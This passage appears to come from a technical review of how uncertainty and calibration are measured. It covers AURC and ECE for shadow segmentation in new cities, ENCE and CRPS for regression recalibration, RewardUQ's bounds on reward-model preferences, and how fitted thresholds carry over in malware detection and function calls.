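They measured AURC because mapping systems often act only on pixels above a confidence threshold. Testing in a new city raised AURC by 0.136 on true shadow pixels but only 0.006 on background pixels, averaged over 63 combinations of network, training method and city.

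AURC uses only the order of the scores, so it can miss a loss of confidence, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 in the probability of shadow on a true shadow pixel. The researchers also calculated a version of AURC that replaces each error with cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. In this example, cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.60. On shadow pixels, this version of AURC increased by an average of 0.315, which was 2.3 times the increase in ordinary AURC.

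Mittal and colleagues conclude that ordinary AURC shows less than half of the damage to calibration. The ratio can't establish that, because it compares a share of wrong pixels with an average logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the same predictions would give an increase of 0.454 and a ratio of 3.3. Better evidence is that the networks' log-odds fell by an average of 0.85 on the shadow pixels they marked correctly, which is enough to turn a probability of 0.90 into 0.79. ECE also rose by 0.064 on the pixels that the networks marked as shadow.

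The ordinary AURC on shadow pixels doesn't test ranking either. These pixels are all truly shadow, so the network is right whenever it gives shadow a probability above 0.5. Every right pixel therefore has higher confidence than every wrong one, and AURC depends only on how much shadow the network misses. For a single image, missing a little over 50% of the shadow instead of 30% would raise AURC by about 0.136. The results are good evidence that the networks miss more shadow in a new city and are less sure of the shadow they find. They don't establish whether confidence became worse at picking out mistakes, because a deployed system has to rank all the pixels together.

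### Predicting numbers instead of labels

A regression model predicts a number, such as the strength of a batch of concrete. It is almost never exactly right, so its uncertainty usually takes the form of a predicted spread around the number. The model is calibrated if the size of its errors matches that spread.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared the measures that researchers use to test this on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They recommend the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). It sorts predictions into $B$ bins by predicted spread, then compares the root-mean-square predicted spread $s_b$ in each bin with the root-mean-square error $e_b$:

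$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|s_b - e_b|}{s_b}$$

If one bin has a predicted spread of 2 and an error of 3, and another has 10 for both, ENCE is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

The researchers applied four recalibration methods to each real dataset, and in nearly every case at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by reporting only a measure that improved.

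Some of this disagreement is expected because the measures test different things. One of them, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is the counterpart of the Brier score for predicted distributions, and both mix accuracy with calibration. A model can have a good CRPS because its predictions are close to the truth, even if its spreads are wrong.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested which measures could be trusted by simulating calibrated predictions and then degrading them. They counted the degradation as detected if a measure got worse by at least 3%. ENCE usually met this threshold, but CRPS generally did not when they cut every predicted spread by 10%. The threshold helps explain this result, because for normally distributed errors such a cut raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.3%, while ENCE rises from near 0 to 0.11. The threshold therefore favours measures whose ideal value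 is 0.

In another test, the researchers multiplied every predicted value by 0.9, and the scores on several measures, including CRPS, improved. They count this as a mistake by the measures, but the improvement may sometimes be real. If the true value is 30 and predictions vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, the average squared error is 100. Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 lowers it to 90, because the reduced variation outweighs the new bias. ENCE is still a reasonable choice for checking predicted spreads, but these tests make its advantage look larger than it is.

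Like ECE, ENCE can't replace a measure of ranking, because a model that gives every prediction the same spread, equal to its overall error, has an ENCE of 0. An evaluator could calculate RCE for regression by using the size of the error as the grade, which would test whether errors grow with predicted spread. Wibbeke and colleagues left out the rank correlation between predicted spread and error, a simpler ranking measure, because a 2024 study had found it inferior to a calibration measure. That is a weak reason, since calibration and ranking measures serve different purposes.

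### Confidence in a preference between two answers

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. It learns from pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer. If answers A and B get rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Rewards of 2.0 and 0.6 give a probability of 0.80, as do rewards of 12.0 and 10.6. The confidence therefore applies to the pair, since a single reward cannot be read as a probability.

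A probability of 0.5 may mean that the answers are equally good or that the model has seen too little data to compare them. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies models that try to distinguish these cases by giving each reward an upper and a lower bound. A preference counts as confident if the bounds of the two answers don't overlap. The paper's ranking score rewards confident right preferences and penalises confident wrong ones. With $T$ right preferences, of which $T_c$ are confident, and $F$ wrong ones, of which $F_c$ are confident, it is

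$$\frac{T_c}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{F_c}{F+\alpha T}$$

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, 500 of them confidently, and gets 300 wrong, 60 of them confidently. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76 for a score with two levels, confident and not confident. At $\alpha = 1$, where accuracy has more influence, it is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. The paper uses $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives 0.52 here. The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how much the user values accuracy, and another value could change the models' ranking.

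The paper also measures ECE for the preference probabilities and a separate calibration error for their bounds. The bound error penalises a lower bound only for being too high and an upper bound only for being too low. A model that always gives bounds of 0 and 1 would have no bound error but would never make a confident choice, so evaluators need the ranking score as well. The paper reports that a model's size and starting point affected performance most, and suggests that many earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned to give rewards.

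### What carries over from one domain to another

Checking whether better scores go with better answers works in all five settings, whether correctness is measured by an exact match, the size of an error or a person's choice between two answers. The numbers fitted in one setting carry over less well to others.

| Chosen or fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from two cities | A third city | No clear gain overall, and worse in 26 of 63 cases |
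| Share of shadow pixels to keep, from two cities | A third city | Fewer errors in all nine cases, but the method largely guarantees this |
| Malware threshold from the past six months | The next month | Average rejection rates from 8.9% to 23.6%, against a target of 11.7% |
| Best confidence ranking on one Android dataset | Three other Android datasets | The same family of methods won on two of the three |

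The temperature result is the most direct evidence about fitted probabilities. Mittal and colleagues chose the temperature on labelled images from the training cities, as someone would have to do before using a network in a new city. With two labels, the temperature could change the probabilities but not their order, and on average it didn't improve them.

Their alternative was to keep a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the most confident, and discard the rest. If confidence falls everywhere, this method still keeps the same share, whereas a fixed probability threshold would reject more pixels. But if the researchers measured errors on true shadow pixels, as they did for AURC, discarding the least confident ones removes missed shadow first and can't raise the error rate. The nine successes are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work when nobody knows where the true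 shadows are. The share that had to be discarded to reach the quality of a locally trained network also varied. The median was 25% of shadow pixels across all the cases where this was possible, but 40% in Phoenix.

Herzog and colleagues reset the malware thresholds every month, aiming for 400 rejections a month. Most confidence scores still led to too few rejections, while one led to about twice as many as intended. HCC made identical predictions with both of its scores, but rejected 10.2% of apps with softmax confidence and 16.2% with the alternative. An analyst team that planned its workload from past scores could therefore be overwhelmed even if the detector hadn't changed.

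The choice of method carried over to other datasets better than the thresholds did. DeepDrebin, or a version of it with a different confidence score, had the best excess AURC on the main dataset and on two of the three others. On the third, AndroZoo, a method based on an older linear detector did best. Because the researchers retrained the detectors on each dataset, these findings support using earlier results to choose a method, but not reusing its fitted values.

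A new kind of task can require changes to the uncertainty score. On function calls, semantic entropy worked worse when it grouped outputs by entailment, as it usually does, than when it grouped identical strings. Grouping calls with the same functions, arguments and values improved AUROC on eight of ten sets of requests, because it ignores the order of the arguments.

Even similar tasks can need different corrections. When Mittal and colleagues repeated their experiment with building outlines, the networks again became less reliable on the objects they were meant to detect. But in Vienna, ECE rose by 0.138 on pixels marked as background and by only 0.034 on pixels marked as buildings, the reverse of the pattern for shadows. A correction aimed at pixels marked as shadow would therefore have addressed the smaller problem if reused for buildings.

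These tests cover transfers between cities, months or datasets within the same kind of task. They don't show whether a correction fitted on trivia questions would work for function calls, where typical probabilities are much higher. Someone moving a score to a new field should first test it on labelled examples from that field. For regression, Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 100 per bin. One test isn't enough if the data drift, since several of the malware rankings got clearly worse within 30 months despite monthly retraining.
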